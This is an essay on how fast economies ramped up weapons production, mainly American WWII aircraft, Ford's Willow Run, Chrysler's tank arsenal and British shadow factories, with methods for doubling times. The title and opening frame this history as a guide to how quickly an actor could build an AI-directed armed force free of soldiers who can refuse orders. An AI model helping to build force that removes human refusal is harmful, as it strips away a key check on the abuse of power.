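# How fast economies have scaled up weapons and drone production, and what that implies for building AI-directed force

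## How a production ramp is measured

A production ramp is the period in which output of a weapon rises from the first unit to its peak rate. Industrial economies have been through several, from the American car plants that switched to aircraft and tanks in the Second World War to the drone makers of Ukraine and Russia. Their history can help estimate how long it would take a government, a company or a faction to make the machines for an armed force directed by artificial intelligence (AI) instead of by soldiers, who can refuse an order. Software can be copied in minutes, but airframes, motors and explosives have to be made in factories, and there is a fair amount of evidence on how quickly factories can increase production.

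The best-documented ramp is probably that of American military aircraft production between 1939 and 1944. The Army Air Forces (AAF), the air arm of the US Army, published its wartime counts in a *Statistical Digest* (1945). According to the chapter *Aircraft and Equipment*, the counts are so good because the AAF was short of aircraft and wanted to know where each one was. Every unit in the United States that held AAF aircraft reported daily by teletype how many it had and how many were out of commission.

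### From design to peak

Most of the work comes before there is any output to measure. Engineers design the weapon and test prototypes, and someone builds or finds a plant. Toolmakers then produce the tooling, meaning the jigs, dies, fixtures and machine tools set up for one particular product. The plant then makes its first unit, and output rises until it peaks. The lead time is the time from the decision or order to the first deliveries in quantity, and for a complicated weapon it can easily be longer than the ramp that follows.

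In 1951, as the Korean War drove a new expansion, the manufacturers' trade body, the Aircraft Industries Association (later the Aerospace Industries Association), laid out the timetable of a typical jet fighter, which ran 48 months from the request for proposals to the first production aircraft. Quotations, review and the award of a design contract took the first seven or eight months. Work on the first experimental aircraft began around month 16, and ground tests of an airframe began at about two years. The military awarded a production contract in the second half of the third year, and the manufacturer began buying raw materials in month 35. Final assembly took only about the last four months.

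These steps overlap, so their durations add up to far more than 48 months. Working out production methods took 22½ months, for example, but began while earlier work was still under way. The critical path, the longest chain of steps that depend on one another, sets the earliest possible finishing date, and speeding up a step outside that chain does not bring that date forward. The timetable probably overstates the time needed somewhat, because the association was pressing for early decisions when it published it and insisted that nobody could skip a step without losing quality.

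Wartime designers were faster than today's, though their aircraft were simpler. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the US Army Air Forces' official history, gives the time from the start of design to the 500th aircraft the services accepted for twelve combat models. Excluding the B-17 bomber, which waited years for a large order, designs begun before 1939 took about 4¼ years on average, and later ones took about three. The P-51 fighter took two. The B-29 heavy bomber took four years to reach its 500th aircraft but three to reach its first production aircraft, so the choice of end point matters.

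Plants had the same kind of gap. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, another chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, a new assembly plant took 31 months on average to go from the start of construction to full operation. The first acceptable aircraft came after 18 months, so a plant typically needed about another year to reach full operation. Enlarging a plant already in production and bringing it up to a new schedule took about 21 months.

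### Targets, capacity, contracts and deliveries

A figure for weapons output can refer to targets, capacity, contracts or deliveries, which can differ by a factor of ten or more. A target is what a leader asks for. Capacity is what manufacturers say they could make if fully funded and supplied. Contracts are promises to pay for units that do not exist yet. Deliveries are finished units that the armed forces have accepted, some of which will be unfit for use.

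President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year in May 1940. American plants made about 6,000 military aircraft that year, and output did not pass 50,000 in a calendar year until 1943. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* puts the industry's maximum capacity in the summer of 1940 at 15,000 aircraft a year, about two and a half times its military output that year. There was still a gap between capacity and output in December 1942, when General Arnold, the AAF's commander, told his staff that the big new plants at Tulsa, Fort Worth, Kansas City and Omaha were running at 20 per cent of capacity or less. Those plants were just getting into production.

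Money does not guarantee contracts either. In the summer of 1940 Congress appropriated $400 million for 4,000 aircraft. Seven weeks later the War Department had signed contracts for 33, because manufacturers were holding out for better terms on profits and taxes. Signed contracts can also take a long time to produce aircraft. In July 1940 Britain had 8,275 aircraft on order and undelivered in the United States. *Aircraft and Equipment* counts 1,507 deliveries to the British Empire in the second half of 1940 and 5,249 in 1941, so eighteen months of deliveries totalled less than the orders outstanding at the start. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had produced an aircraft. Older plants and their extensions had made everything until then.

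Published totals are most likely to hide the last step, from delivered to usable. In May 1941 one AAF fighter group had 30 per cent of its aircraft out of commission for lack of spare parts. By that summer the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new deliveries as a source of parts. *The Production Record* mainly blames the AAF for failing to plan for spares, but it also notes that manufacturers at times neglected spares to keep up a good record on complete aircraft. Many aircraft also needed changes before they could go to a particular theatre of war, and at the peak more than 45,000 people worked in centres that did nothing else.

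Plants may lack the tools, engines, materials or trained managers to produce at their claimed capacity, so a capacity claim is not evidence of deliveries. American officials faced this problem again in 1951, when they had to slow airframe production to match the supply of engines. Low deliveries do not prove low capacity either. During 1944, US munitions output fell because the government had cut its requirements, although plants could have made more.

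### Doubling time

The usual way to compare the speed of ramps of different sizes is the doubling time, the time in which the rate of output doubles. If output grows at a steady percentage rate, then after a time t it has multiplied by 2 raised to the power t/d, where d is the doubling time. Taking logarithms and solving for d gives

d = t × ln 2 / ln(output₂ / output₁)

where output₁ and output₂ are the rates at the start and end of the interval. Both have to be the same kind of figure, so deliveries against deliveries.

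The table gives the American totals. The counts of acceptances and deliveries from 1940 on come from *Aircraft and Equipment* and include US-financed production in Canada. The 1939 figure comes from *The Production Record*, as do the airframe weights, which include spare parts.

| Year | Military aircraft accepted | Military aircraft delivered | Airframe weight (million lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | – | – |
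| 1940 | 6,028 | 3,611 (July–December) | 24.6 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 18,466 | 90.5 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 46,907 | 314.8 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 84,853 | 758.8 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 96,270 | 1,101.1 |

From 1942 to 1943, deliveries rose by a factor of 84,853 / 46,907, or 1.81. The natural logarithm of 1.81 is about 0.593, that of 2 is 0.693, and t is 12 months, so the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 0.593, or about 14 months. The doubling time was about nine months from 1941 to 1942. From 1943 to 1944, deliveries rose by a factor of only 1.13, which gives a doubling time of about 66 months.

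The 66-month figure is misleading because production peaked during 1944 and was then deliberately cut back. Monthly acceptances reached 9,086 in March and had fallen to 6,585 by December. The year's total still exceeded that of 1943 because 1944 began near the peak, so the formula gives a result that looks like slow growth. Measured monthly, output doubled about every ten months from January 1940, when the services accepted 255 aircraft, to the peak 50 months later.

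Doubling times are also sensitive to small differences in counting when growth is close to zero. Acceptances and deliveries differ by less than 2 per cent in each of the years 1942 to 1944. Both series give a doubling time of about 14 months for 1942–43, but for 1943–44 acceptances give 76 months and deliveries give 66. Probably the most anyone should say about 1943–44 is that growth had nearly stopped.

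Early in a ramp, a small base can make the doubling time misleadingly short. The services accepted three B-29s in 1942 and 92 in 1943, a doubling time of about two and a half months. No manufacturer could have sustained that rate. The increase mostly reflects a plant starting to work, and the formula is undefined for a ramp that starts from zero. A very short doubling time for a new weapon is therefore of little use without the starting number.

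### Units and weight

Counting units works if the unit stays the same, but American aircraft got heavier on average during the Second World War. *The Production Record* counts 2,141 military aircraft built in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, a 45-fold rise. By weight, US aircraft output rose about 64-fold over the same period. This comparison is rough because the weight figure appears to include civilian aircraft. The gap is much wider in the official history's figures for 1940 to 1944, which cover military aircraft on both measures. Output rose about 16-fold by number and 45-fold by weight.

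The reason is that the mix of aircraft changed. Early production included many light trainers, because pilots had to learn to fly first. Between 1943 and 1944, acceptances of trainers fell from 19,942 to 7,578, while those of heavy and very heavy bombers rose from 9,616 to 16,334. Applying the formula to airframe weight for those two years gives a doubling time of about 22 months, a third of the figure by units. American industry's output was still growing quite fast when the number of aircraft it built each year had almost levelled off.

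In Germany, by contrast, counting aircraft overstated growth. As Allied bombing grew heavier, German plants shifted to single-engine fighters, and the average airframe weight fell from about 7,000 pounds in 1941 to a little over 4,000 in 1944. German output rose by just under 60 per cent from 1943 to 1944 by number, but by only 23 per cent by weight. Measured by number, German output grew several times faster than American output that year, but measured by weight, American output grew by 45 per cent, about twice the German rate.

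Weight is a better measure than units for these aircraft, but it is not a universal one. It worked in the 1940s because the airframe, engine and propeller made up most of an aircraft's cost. The Aerospace Industries Association estimated their share at 85 to 90 per cent around 1941. By 1951, it estimated, the airframe and engine made up only about half the cost and electronics the rest, so airframe weight had become a poorer guide to the total effort of producing an aircraft. Engineering hours per aircraft in an initial order of fighters also rose, from 414 in 1941–42 to more than 3,300 a decade later.

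Weight would probably mislead even more for small drones, which are largely batteries, radios, cameras and chips. Counting units can also mislead, because a cheap drone that a pilot steers into a target a few miles away counts the same as a long-range attack drone. An annual total in the millions, such as Ukraine's, therefore depends on which type makes up most of it. The safest comparison is within one class of weapon, or better, one model, with the starting rate given.

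### Gaps in the record

The American figures are unusually open. *The Production Record* had no official statistics for the Soviet Union, one of the largest producers of the war, so it relied on a speech from early 1946 in which Stalin spoke of a rate of 40,000 aircraft a year during 1944. It then estimated Soviet airframe weight from that number by assuming that the aircraft were light. The estimate may be about right, but it rests on a claim by a head of government who had every reason to sound strong.

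States at war may exaggerate their output to frighten an enemy or reassure an ally, or they may conceal it, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a reported figure is too high or too low. Figures for a war still in progress deserve more suspicion than those for 1944, which historians could check against factory and air force records after the war.

Failed ramps are harder to account for because they leave less data. The table of twelve aircraft from design to 500th unit can include only aircraft that reached a 500th unit. It omits the P-75 fighter, of which Fisher Body's Cleveland plant built 14 in all. Higgins Aircraft received a plant at New Orleans that cost more than $23 million and produced two C-46 transports before the war ended. The average of 31 months presumably excludes plants like this, which never reach full operation. The AAF's attempts to save aluminium by making aircraft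 of steel and wood also came to little. Averages drawn from the successes are best read as the time a successful ramp takes, and they don't measure how often ramps fail.

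## Converting car plants to aircraft and tanks, 1940–1944

In 1940 American car makers led the world in mass production, and many people expected them to turn out aircraft far faster than the small aircraft firms could. After Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year, Henry Ford announced that his company could make 1,000 aircraft of a standard design a day. In December Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers proposed using idle capacity in the car plants to make 500 fighters a day. Both numbers were far too high. At the peak, in March 1944, the whole country produced about 290 military aircraft a day, including 114 fighters.

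Conversion means turning a civilian plant, its workforce and its suppliers over to weapons, but much of the car industry's best-known war production came from new buildings. Ford built new plants for bombers and aircraft engines, Chrysler built its tank plant on farmland, and Buick, Studebaker and Chevrolet built new engine plants. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, no car maker would give up its place in a booming car market by converting its factories unless its competitors did the same, so the government paid for new ones. The car makers mainly contributed managers, engineers and working methods, and to a lesser extent machinery and floor space.

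### Willow Run

William Knudsen, who had left the presidency of General Motors to help run the government's production effort, met the car makers in October 1940 and asked them to make parts for 12,000 bombers. He expected them to use the plants and tools they already had. The Air Corps thought car factories lacked the space and clearances for final assembly, so aircraft firms would assemble the bombers in new government plants.

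The Air Corps formed a pool of three companies to build the B-24, a four-engine bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft. Ford would make 100 sets of parts, called knock-down kits, each month at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan. Consolidated would assemble half the kits at Fort Worth, and Douglas would assemble the other half at Tulsa. In the spring of 1941 the government raised Ford's share to 150 kits and 200 complete aircraft a month, and Ford roughly tripled the size of the planned plant.

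Construction of Ford's Willow Run bomber plant began in March 1941, according to SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2*. The Henry Ford museum's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* dates the first production of parts to September 1941 and the plant's dedication to 22 October. The plant eventually had more than seven million square feet of floor space, compared with 9.6 million for the entire American airframe industry at the start of 1940.

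Ford was quick to start making parts, doing so within six months of breaking ground, but it did not deliver a complete B-24 until September 1942. That was 18 months after construction began, the average for a new American assembly plant. *Aircraft and Equipment* lists 24 acceptances from Willow Run in 1942, 1,291 in 1943, 3,991 in 1944 and 1,486 in 1945.

Some accounts give 56 aircraft for 1942 instead of 24. The AAF probably accepted 24, because its figures for the individual plants add up exactly to its total of 1,164 B-24s for that year. That number also agrees with History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*, which puts Ford's complete aircraft at 1,315 by the end of 1943. The 56 may include aircraft that Ford had finished but the AAF had not yet accepted.

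While Willow Run lagged, Consolidated had to supply Fort Worth and Tulsa with kits from its home plant in San Diego. In September 1943 the AAF's Materiel Command lost hope that Ford would meet its schedule and proposed that the government take over the plant's management. The War Department decided against a takeover but put strong pressure on Ford, apparently with good results. From 1943 to 1944 Willow Run's output tripled, a doubling time of about seven months.

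Ford's Willow Run plant averaged 108 complete aircraft a month in 1943 and 333 a month in 1944, so it probably passed the planned 200 a month around the end of 1943. That would be about 33 months after construction began, while new assembly plants took an average of 31 months to reach full operation. By this rough comparison, Willow Run was only a little slower than average, and its poor reputation may owe a lot to what Ford had promised.

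### How many, and how fast at the peak

Ford's Willow Run plant built 6,792 complete B-24 bombers (6,791 in some sources) and 1,893 kits. Each kit held about 80 per cent of the parts for a B-24 and travelled to Fort Worth or Tulsa in two tractor-trailers. The total often given for Willow Run, 8,685 bombers, includes these kits, so adding it to the output of Fort Worth and Tulsa counts some aircraft twice.

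The figures for the peak month differ more. The AAF's official history gives 428 complete B-24s in August 1944. The Henry Ford gives 453 aircraft in 468 working hours in April 1944, or about one an hour. The higher number may include kits, although the museum calls them all airplanes. The month Ford reached the hourly rate is also unclear, because the museum's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant* says Ford had reached it by March.

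The best figure for Willow Run's peak is 428 B-24s a month, which it reached 41 months after construction began. Ford's heritage page, *We Played a Major Role in the "Arsenal of Democracy"*, gives 540 aircraft a month by the end of the war. That cannot be right for complete aircraft, because the AAF never accepted more than 436 B-24s from all plants together in any month of 1945. The often-quoted 650 a month was Ford's target in September 1944, when the government cut its B-24 orders because it needed the larger B-29 for the war against Japan. Acceptances of B-24s from all plants then fell from 783 in September to 469 in December.

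### Drawings, tools and workers

Before the war, aircraft firms worked in small batches. Skilled mechanics assembled each aircraft and adjusted the parts as they went, so the drawings did not have to be complete. When Ford took on the B-24, it found drawings for only about 80 per cent of the aircraft, and some of those contradicted one another. Aircraft drawings also often left out tolerances, the permitted errors in a part's dimensions, because an experienced mechanic would know what was acceptable. Most of Ford's new workers had never built an aircraft, so its engineers redrew the whole bomber, turning 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000.

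Airframes also needed different tooling. Most car parts are rigid enough for a worker to hold together and fasten. An airframe is largely thin aluminium sheet bent into complicated curves, and it needs a large fixture to hold its shape while workers rivet it. A B-24 had more than 300,000 rivets in over 500 sizes. The Henry Ford museum's *Flow Chart for B-24 Production at the Willow Run Bomber Plant, 1944* shows how Ford eventually assembled the bombers. Workers joined each fuselage to the centre section of the wing and the landing gear, then moved it along one of four parallel lines to add the nose and tail. The four lines merged into two, where workers fitted wingtips and engines, and then into one for finishing and fuelling.

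Ford's aircraft-engine plant shows how little of a car maker's equipment could be reused. In September 1940 Ford agreed to build engines under licence from Pratt & Whitney, in a new plant next to its River Rouge works at Dearborn. The company's existing tools met only about 10 per cent of the plant's needs, and toolmakers had to produce the rest.

Ford's engineers at first thought the job easy and the precision excessive, but they changed their minds after studying what the engines had to do. A Ford V8 of the 1930s produced about 85 horsepower. Car engines weighed nearly seven pounds per horsepower and rarely ran above 22 per cent of their maximum. Aircraft engines produced 1,000 to 2,000 horsepower, weighed one or two pounds per horsepower, and regularly ran at full power. Of the roughly 15,500 people who eventually worked at the plant, 3,000 were inspectors.

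The car companies had a commercial reason to play down how much they could convert. They said 10 or 15 per cent of their machine tools could be converted, while the machine-tool makers and union leaders said 50. By June 1942, less than five months after the government stopped civilian car production, about 66 per cent of the industry's machine tools were doing war work. This doesn't contradict Ford's figure of 10 per cent, which was for one much more demanding product. The 66 per cent covers every kind of war work, including military trucks, which a car maker could build with little change. Vehicles and vehicle parts had made up more than 70 per cent of the industry's munitions by value in 1940.

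Converting a plant did not always save time. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* puts the average time to convert a car-engine factory to full production of aircraft engines at about 23 months, the same as for building a new engine plant. Making the special machinery took about as long as putting up a building, so starting with an existing building saved no time. For other products, conversion was usually quicker than new construction. Aircraft firms needed 28 months on average to switch a working plant from one type of aircraft to another and reach full production, though they usually kept making the old type for much of that time.

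### Fixed tooling and changing designs

Ford's methods worked best if the design stayed the same. The company replaced the soft metal dies that aircraft firms used to shape aluminium with hard steel ones, which were more precise and lasted longer. It also laid out a complete assembly line from the start, whereas most aircraft firms moved to line production in stages. The AAF kept asking for changes to the B-24, and each one then required slow, expensive changes to the line.

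By 1943 critics were calling Ford's Willow Run bomber plant "Will it Run". Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and again in February 1943. Ford's managers blamed the trouble on design changes, but Truman wanted finished bombers.

He had a point, because other plants also had to cope with changes. Consolidated was building the same bomber at San Diego and more than doubled its output in 1943, though it had a long head start and tooling that was presumably easier to alter. Chrysler made more than 6,000 changes to the Wright aircraft engine it built under licence. According to *The Production Record*, Ford found it hard to adapt car methods to airframes and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had first sought. The AAF's historians still thought many causes of delay were outside Ford's control.

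Freezing the design would have solved Ford's problem but left crews with aircraft that didn't meet their needs. The AAF had hoped to build its expansion around a few proven models, but its crews fought in deserts and in the Arctic, against enemies who kept improving their own aircraft. Depending on the theatre, they needed more armour, guns, range or radio equipment. The historians thought that freezing the 1940 models on the scale Reuther proposed might have been disastrous.

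The AAF's compromise was the modification centre. A factory built a standard aircraft, and mechanics at a separate site then added the latest changes and the equipment for a particular theatre. The idea came from General George Brett, who visited Britain in 1941 and found British depots struggling to modify the American aircraft they received. The first centre opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in late January 1942. The AAF wanted the manufacturers to run the centres, but the manufacturers had no spare capacity, so the AAF turned to the airlines, which already had maintenance shops. One of the first jobs, at Minneapolis in February 1942, was preparing the B-25 bombers that raided Tokyo that April.

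Twelve modification centres were working by July 1942, and 28 operated at some point in the war. They still could not keep up with demand, and the AAF's own repair depots were modifying 500 aircraft a month in the summer of 1942. At the end of 1943, modification still took up 40 to 50 per cent of the depots' work. The AAF tried to reduce the load that year by agreeing on one standard set of changes for Europe and another for the war against Japan, but this had little success because each theatre kept asking for different changes.

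A part that workers could fit in minutes on the assembly line might take hundreds of hours to add to a finished aircraft. Most modifications took between a dozen and several hundred hours, but in one extreme case mechanics spent 8,000 hours on an aircraft that had taken 9,000 to build. The AAF began moving more changes back to the assembly lines only in the summer of 1944, when output was high enough for it to risk some delay. Until then, the modification centres kept production figures high by doing much of the work after the aircraft had been counted as produced.

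### Engines and tanks

Car makers were much better suited to building aircraft engines than airframes. Aircraft engines were harder to make than car engines, but both consist of machined metal parts, and they differed much less than car bodies and airframes did. The car industry built well over half of all American aircraft engines between July 1940 and August 1945, and probably two-thirds of those for combat aircraft. In the peak month, August 1944, it built about three-quarters of combat engines. National output of military aircraft engines rose from under 16,000 in 1940 to 256,912 in 1944, doubling about once a year.

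Most of the car makers worked from other firms' designs. Ford, Buick, Chevrolet and Nash-Kelvinator built Pratt & Whitney engines, Dodge and Studebaker built Wright engines, and Packard built Rolls-Royce's Merlin. Dodge's Chicago plant had as much floor space as the whole American aircraft-engine industry had at the start of 1941. Ford's engine plant seems to have started production well before its bomber plant at Willow Run. In March 1942, six months before Ford delivered its first bomber, Robert Lovett of the War Department reported that the company could double its daily output of 2,000-horsepower engines if it could get the aluminium. If Lovett was right, aluminium was already the main limit on Ford's engine output 18 months after it took the job.

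Chrysler's tank arsenal, north of Detroit, started faster than either Ford plant. Before he had ever seen a tank, K. T. Keller, Chrysler's president, told the Army that his company could build them. *15 Aug 1940*, a page in the online Second World War database WW2DB, dates the Army's contract with Chrysler to build the plant to 15 August 1940 and the delivery of the first tank, an M3, to 24 April 1941. The first tank therefore came just over eight months after the contract, although construction crews had begun preparing the site only in September and had worked through a winter of mud and snow.

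Chrysler delivered the first tank on the day the Army dedicated the plant, so the delivery was partly ceremonial and its date is a poor guide to when tanks began to arrive in quantity. The record month, December 1942, is a better measure. WW2DB's *Detroit Arsenal Tank Plant file photo* gives 896 tanks for that month, by which time the plant had switched from the M3 to the M4. The record came 28 months after the contract, while Willow Run reached its peak 41 months after construction began. *Tank History* puts the arsenal's wartime total at 22,234, about a quarter of all American tanks.

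A tank is a heavy vehicle made of thick, rigid parts, so assembling one was closer to what Chrysler's workers and engineers already knew. The comparison with Willow Run still makes the car makers look a little better than it should, because a B-24 bomber was much larger and more complicated than an M4 tank.

The car makers also made a large share of the parts for aircraft that other firms assembled. Subcontractors produced about 30 per cent of American airframe weight during the war, and the car industry accounted for almost all of that. Among car makers, only Ford and General Motors' Eastern Aircraft Division assembled complete aircraft on a large scale.

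### Whether car makers were faster

Most American combat aircraft of the war took two to three years to go from the start of design to the fifth aircraft. Nearly every model then took more than another year to reach the 500th. These measures probably come from Lilley and colleagues' *Problems of accelerating aircraft production during World War II* (1946), which the AAF's historians also used for their account of Willow Run. Starting the second measure at the fifth aircraft presumably excludes the first few, which a firm might build largely by hand. The two intervals add up to three or four years or somewhat more, which roughly fits the official history's averages for the 500th aircraft.

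A car maker building under licence could skip the design stage, so the fair comparison is with aircraft firms that were also setting up production of an existing model. *Aircraft and Equipment* is the source for the table, which gives acceptances of the named aircraft. The table includes San Diego, Consolidated's established B-24 plant, for reference.

| Plant | Operator | Aircraft | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
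|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Run | Ford | B-24 heavy bomber | 24 | 1,291 | 3,991 |
| Linden | General Motors (Eastern) | Navy fighters | 23 | 1,437 | 3,130 |
| Trenton | General Motors (Eastern) | Navy light bombers | 3 | 1,109 | 3,481 |
| Fort Worth | Consolidated | B-24 and its transport version | 50 | 1,233 | 1,751 |
| Long Beach | Douglas | B-17 heavy bomber | 85 | 952 | 1,271 |
| Burbank | Vega (Lockheed) | B-17 heavy bomber | 68 | 887 | 1,244 |
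| Kansas City | North American | B-25 medium bomber | 435 | 1,701 | 3,012 |
| San Diego | Consolidated | B-24 heavy bomber | 1,123 | 2,345 | 2,450 |

The aircraft firms started faster. North American signed its contract for the Kansas City plant in February or March 1941, about when Ford broke ground, and had delivered 435 bombers by the end of 1942, compared with 24 from Ford. North American's B-25 was smaller than Ford's B-24, and General Motors' Fisher Body division supplied some of the subassemblies, so this is not purely a comparison of the aircraft and car industries. But Douglas and Vega were also ahead of Ford in 1942 while setting up to build another four-engine bomber, the B-17, under licence from Boeing.

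Once production was under way, Ford's output grew faster than Long Beach's or Burbank's. It passed both in 1943, and in 1944 Ford made about three times as many bombers as either, not counting its kits. Much of this was due to the size of Ford's Willow Run plant. In 1944 Willow Run produced more airframe weight than any other plant in the country, close to a tenth of the national total. A plant that big would outproduce the others if it worked at all, so its total is weak evidence that car methods were better.

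General Motors' record is stronger evidence in favor of the car makers. Its Trenton plant had delivered three aircraft by the end of 1942 and 1,112 by the end of 1943, so it went from the fifth to the 500th in less than a year. But the Trenton and Linden plants built single-engine aircraft, which are much easier to assemble than a B-24, and Grumman, an established navy supplier, had already put the designs into production. The kind of aircraft probably mattered more than whether a car maker ran the plant.

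Some aircraft manufacturers argued that they could have matched Willow Run's output sooner and more cheaply. They might have done so at one plant, but they were already short of managers. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 each five years later. *The Production Record* cites a study that found that the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on the whole expansion. Ford and General Motors had managers and engineers whom the aircraft firms could not have hired quickly. The AAF's historians judged the Ford experiment worth backing because the aircraft industry was too small to do the job alone.

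Neither industry avoided a slow increase in output after the first few aircraft. Ford probably delivered its 500th B-24 in the second half of 1943, about a year after its fifth, although San Diego had been producing the bomber since before Willow Run existed. Kansas City also took up to a year to reach 500 aircraft with an established model. Starting with a finished design saved these plants two or three years of development, but they still needed most of a year to go from a handful of aircraft to several hundred.

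## British shadow factories and other capacity prepared before a war

Building, tooling and training take up much of the lead time for a new aircraft or engine plant, and a government can pay for them before a war starts. Latent capacity is plant, tools and trained staff prepared before anyone needs them. Britain created a good deal of it from 1936 through its shadow factories. The government paid for and owned these factories, and private firms, at first car makers, managed them for a fee. Despite the name, Britain made little attempt to hide them.

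### Who decided, and why

The Air Ministry had plans for a shadow industry by the end of the 1920s. In 1934 Lord Weir and two others proposed that the government arrange, at least on paper, for firms to run new munitions plants. Weir, an industrialist who had been President of the Air Council in the First World War, became an adviser to the ministry the following year and usually gets the credit for the scheme.

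According to Ritchie's *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41*, the Air Ministry built the first shadow factories to meet a peacetime deadline, though it always saw them as useful in a war. In 1936 the government adopted Scheme F, an expansion of the Royal Air Force (RAF) due for completion by the end of March 1939. To meet that date, it moved £12 million of planned spending forward into 1937 and 1938 without working out whether industry could absorb the money. The new budget implied nearly 4,000 aircraft in 1937, when even the ministry's earlier hope of 3,000 had been optimistic. Sir Christopher Bullock, the ministry's senior official, proposed using the car firms it had been keeping in reserve for wartime.

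Lord Swinton, the Secretary of State for Air, wrote to the car makers on 24 March 1936. *Democracy at a disadvantage?* (Forbes 2014) reports that they did not sign contracts until November 1937. Construction started well before that, in some cases before the Air Ministry had agreed a price for the land. The firms received a management fee and payment for the time their technical staff spent installing machinery, and they did not have to give up workers or equipment from their own factories. The buildings and machinery remained government property, according to Grace's Guide. By December 1938 the ministry had approved about £11 million of capital spending on shadow factories.

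Most of the firms made engine parts, but Austin and Rootes also built complete bombers in new government factories. In 1938 the ministry brought in two electrical manufacturers, English Electric and Metropolitan-Vickers. It also began paying for new plants run by the established aircraft firms. *Factories and Plant* (Hornby, 1958) reports that by the end of 1939 these firms managed at least as many shadow factories as firms from outside the industry did.

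### Splitting an engine between five firms

The first big job was the Mercury, a nine-cylinder engine made by the Bristol Aeroplane Company for the Blenheim light bomber and several other aircraft. The ministry wanted 4,000 by April 1939. It would have preferred each car firm to make half of the engine, so that more firms would learn most of the job before a war. Bristol and the car makers wanted each firm to make one small section. They argued that the ministry's plan would double the cost of jigs, fixtures and gauges, when British toolmakers were already stretched, and would need far more supervision from Bristol.

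Disney, the ministry's director of aeronautical production, thought the car makers' plan was cumbersome and vulnerable to bombing, because the loss of one factory could stop all the others. Swinton shared this worry but gave way to save time. Seven firms were to take part, but two dropped out, leaving five. Daimler made the crankcase, Standard the cylinders, Rover the pistons, connecting rods and valves, and Humber, a Rootes company, the blower that forced air into the engine. Austin made the crankshaft and reduction gear. Austin and Bristol assembled and tested the engines. The planners divided the work so that each car firm had roughly 700 hours of labour on every engine.

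Bristol used its own machining times to tell the firms how much floor space they needed and which machine tools to buy. It supplied drawings, process sheets and manuals, trained the firms' staff alongside its own, and set up an office to coordinate the group. As soon as part of a new factory was usable, the firm installed a few machines there and made parts for test engines while the builders finished the rest.

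Sir Herbert Austin, who chaired the group, thought special-purpose machines would give higher output. But the first firm order was for only 1,500 complete engines, and Bristol might change the design afterwards. The firms therefore copied Bristol's machinery, which was mostly general-purpose, whereas Ford later chose special-purpose machinery at Willow Run.

The scheme still had serious delays. In March 1936 the only drawings of the new Mercury version were experimental. By February 1937 Humber had received from Bristol only 210 of the 3,000 drawings it needed for jigs and tools. Humber also had trouble making the blower, and by December its delays threatened the whole group's output. The ministry, meanwhile, had not decided what to order next. In early 1938 Disney unofficially advised the factory managers to slow down to the pace of the slowest firm so that they would not run out of work.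 A second large order came only in March, after Germany annexed Austria.

| Month | Engines delivered in the month | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|
| June 1938 | 42 | 72 |
| September 1938 | 96 | 218 |
| June 1939 | 340 | 3,147 |
| September 1939 | 342 | 4,269 |
| June 1940 | 747 | 8,317 |

These figures from Ritchie suggest that output rose faster than the monthly numbers show. The cumulative total grew by about 325 engines a month between September 1938 and June 1939, so the group was probably making about 340 a month by the end of 1938. All the firms hit their target rate in October 1938. Output then levelled off, apparently because the ministry was asking for only 80 engines a week (about 350 a month). After war broke out, the ministry asked for 100 a week and then 150. Monthly deliveries more than doubled in nine months, a doubling time of about eight months.

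The group passed 4,000 engines around September 1939, about five months after the original deadline. Ritchie found no evidence that a shortage of engines held up aircraft production in those years. The shadow engines were expensive only at first. The first 500 cost an average of £1,915 each, against about £1,490 at Bristol, but the next 500 cost £1,306 each.

### Castle Bromwich

In 1938 the Air Ministry accepted a proposal for the car maker Lord Nuffield to mass-produce the Spitfire fighter. His organisation would manage a new factory at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham, with more than a million square feet of floor space and a capacity of 240 aircraft a month. Hornby calls it by far the largest shadow factory planned. Officials expected it to add greatly to Spitfire output in the second half of 1940.

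In May 1940 Castle Bromwich was only about to start production. Churchill's new government had just created a Ministry of Aircraft Production under Lord Beaverbrook. On 20 May Beaverbrook told Vickers-Armstrong, which owned the Spitfire's maker, to take the factory over from Nuffield.

Vickers found that the tooling was incomplete. Until it was finished, workers had to make many machined parts by precision methods for which the factory had neither machines nor staff. The factory had too few jigs for assembling wings, so Vickers ordered 24 more. The system for moving work through the machine department had broken down, and Vickers brought in the equipment maker Joseph Lucas to reorganise it, which took until July. Experienced staff from other Vickers factories helped introduce a new production control system.

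The Castle Bromwich factory delivered an average of 39 Spitfires a month from July to September 1940 and 76 a month from October to December. Its output from April to June is uncertain but was probably only a few a month, as production was just beginning. The increase helped offset losses at the main Spitfire works in Southampton, where deliveries fell from 121 a month to 59 after German bombers hit it on 26 September. At the end of 1940 Castle Bromwich was still making less than a third of its planned 240 a month, but by 1943 it was supplying 70 per cent of all Spitfires.

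It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to Vickers. Output at a new factory normally rises quickly in its first months, and Ritchie acknowledges that Castle Bromwich may have overcome many of its early problems before Vickers took over.

### Why the engines came sooner

The Mercury group had a two-year head start, which explains most of the difference. Shadow factories usually seem to have taken about two years to start production, whether they made engines or aircraft. The Mercury group made its first few dozen engines a little over two years after Swinton's letters, and Castle Bromwich began production about two years after it was approved. The Rootes factory at Speke, which the ministry planned in 1936, started making Blenheims in 1938. Ford began work on a Rolls-Royce Merlin engine plant near Manchester in 1939 and delivered the first engines in 1941.

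Within about six months of starting production, the Mercury group was probably delivering most of what the ministry wanted, while Castle Bromwich was far below its planned rate at the same stage. As in the United States, engines were closer than airframes to what car firms already made, although Forbes notes that planners overestimated the similarity and by 1938 had accepted that the work needed mostly new plant. Each Mercury firm had to learn only about a fifth of the job and copied methods that already worked at Bristol. Nuffield's managers had to set up nearly everything for a complete fighter at a new site, on a much larger scale.

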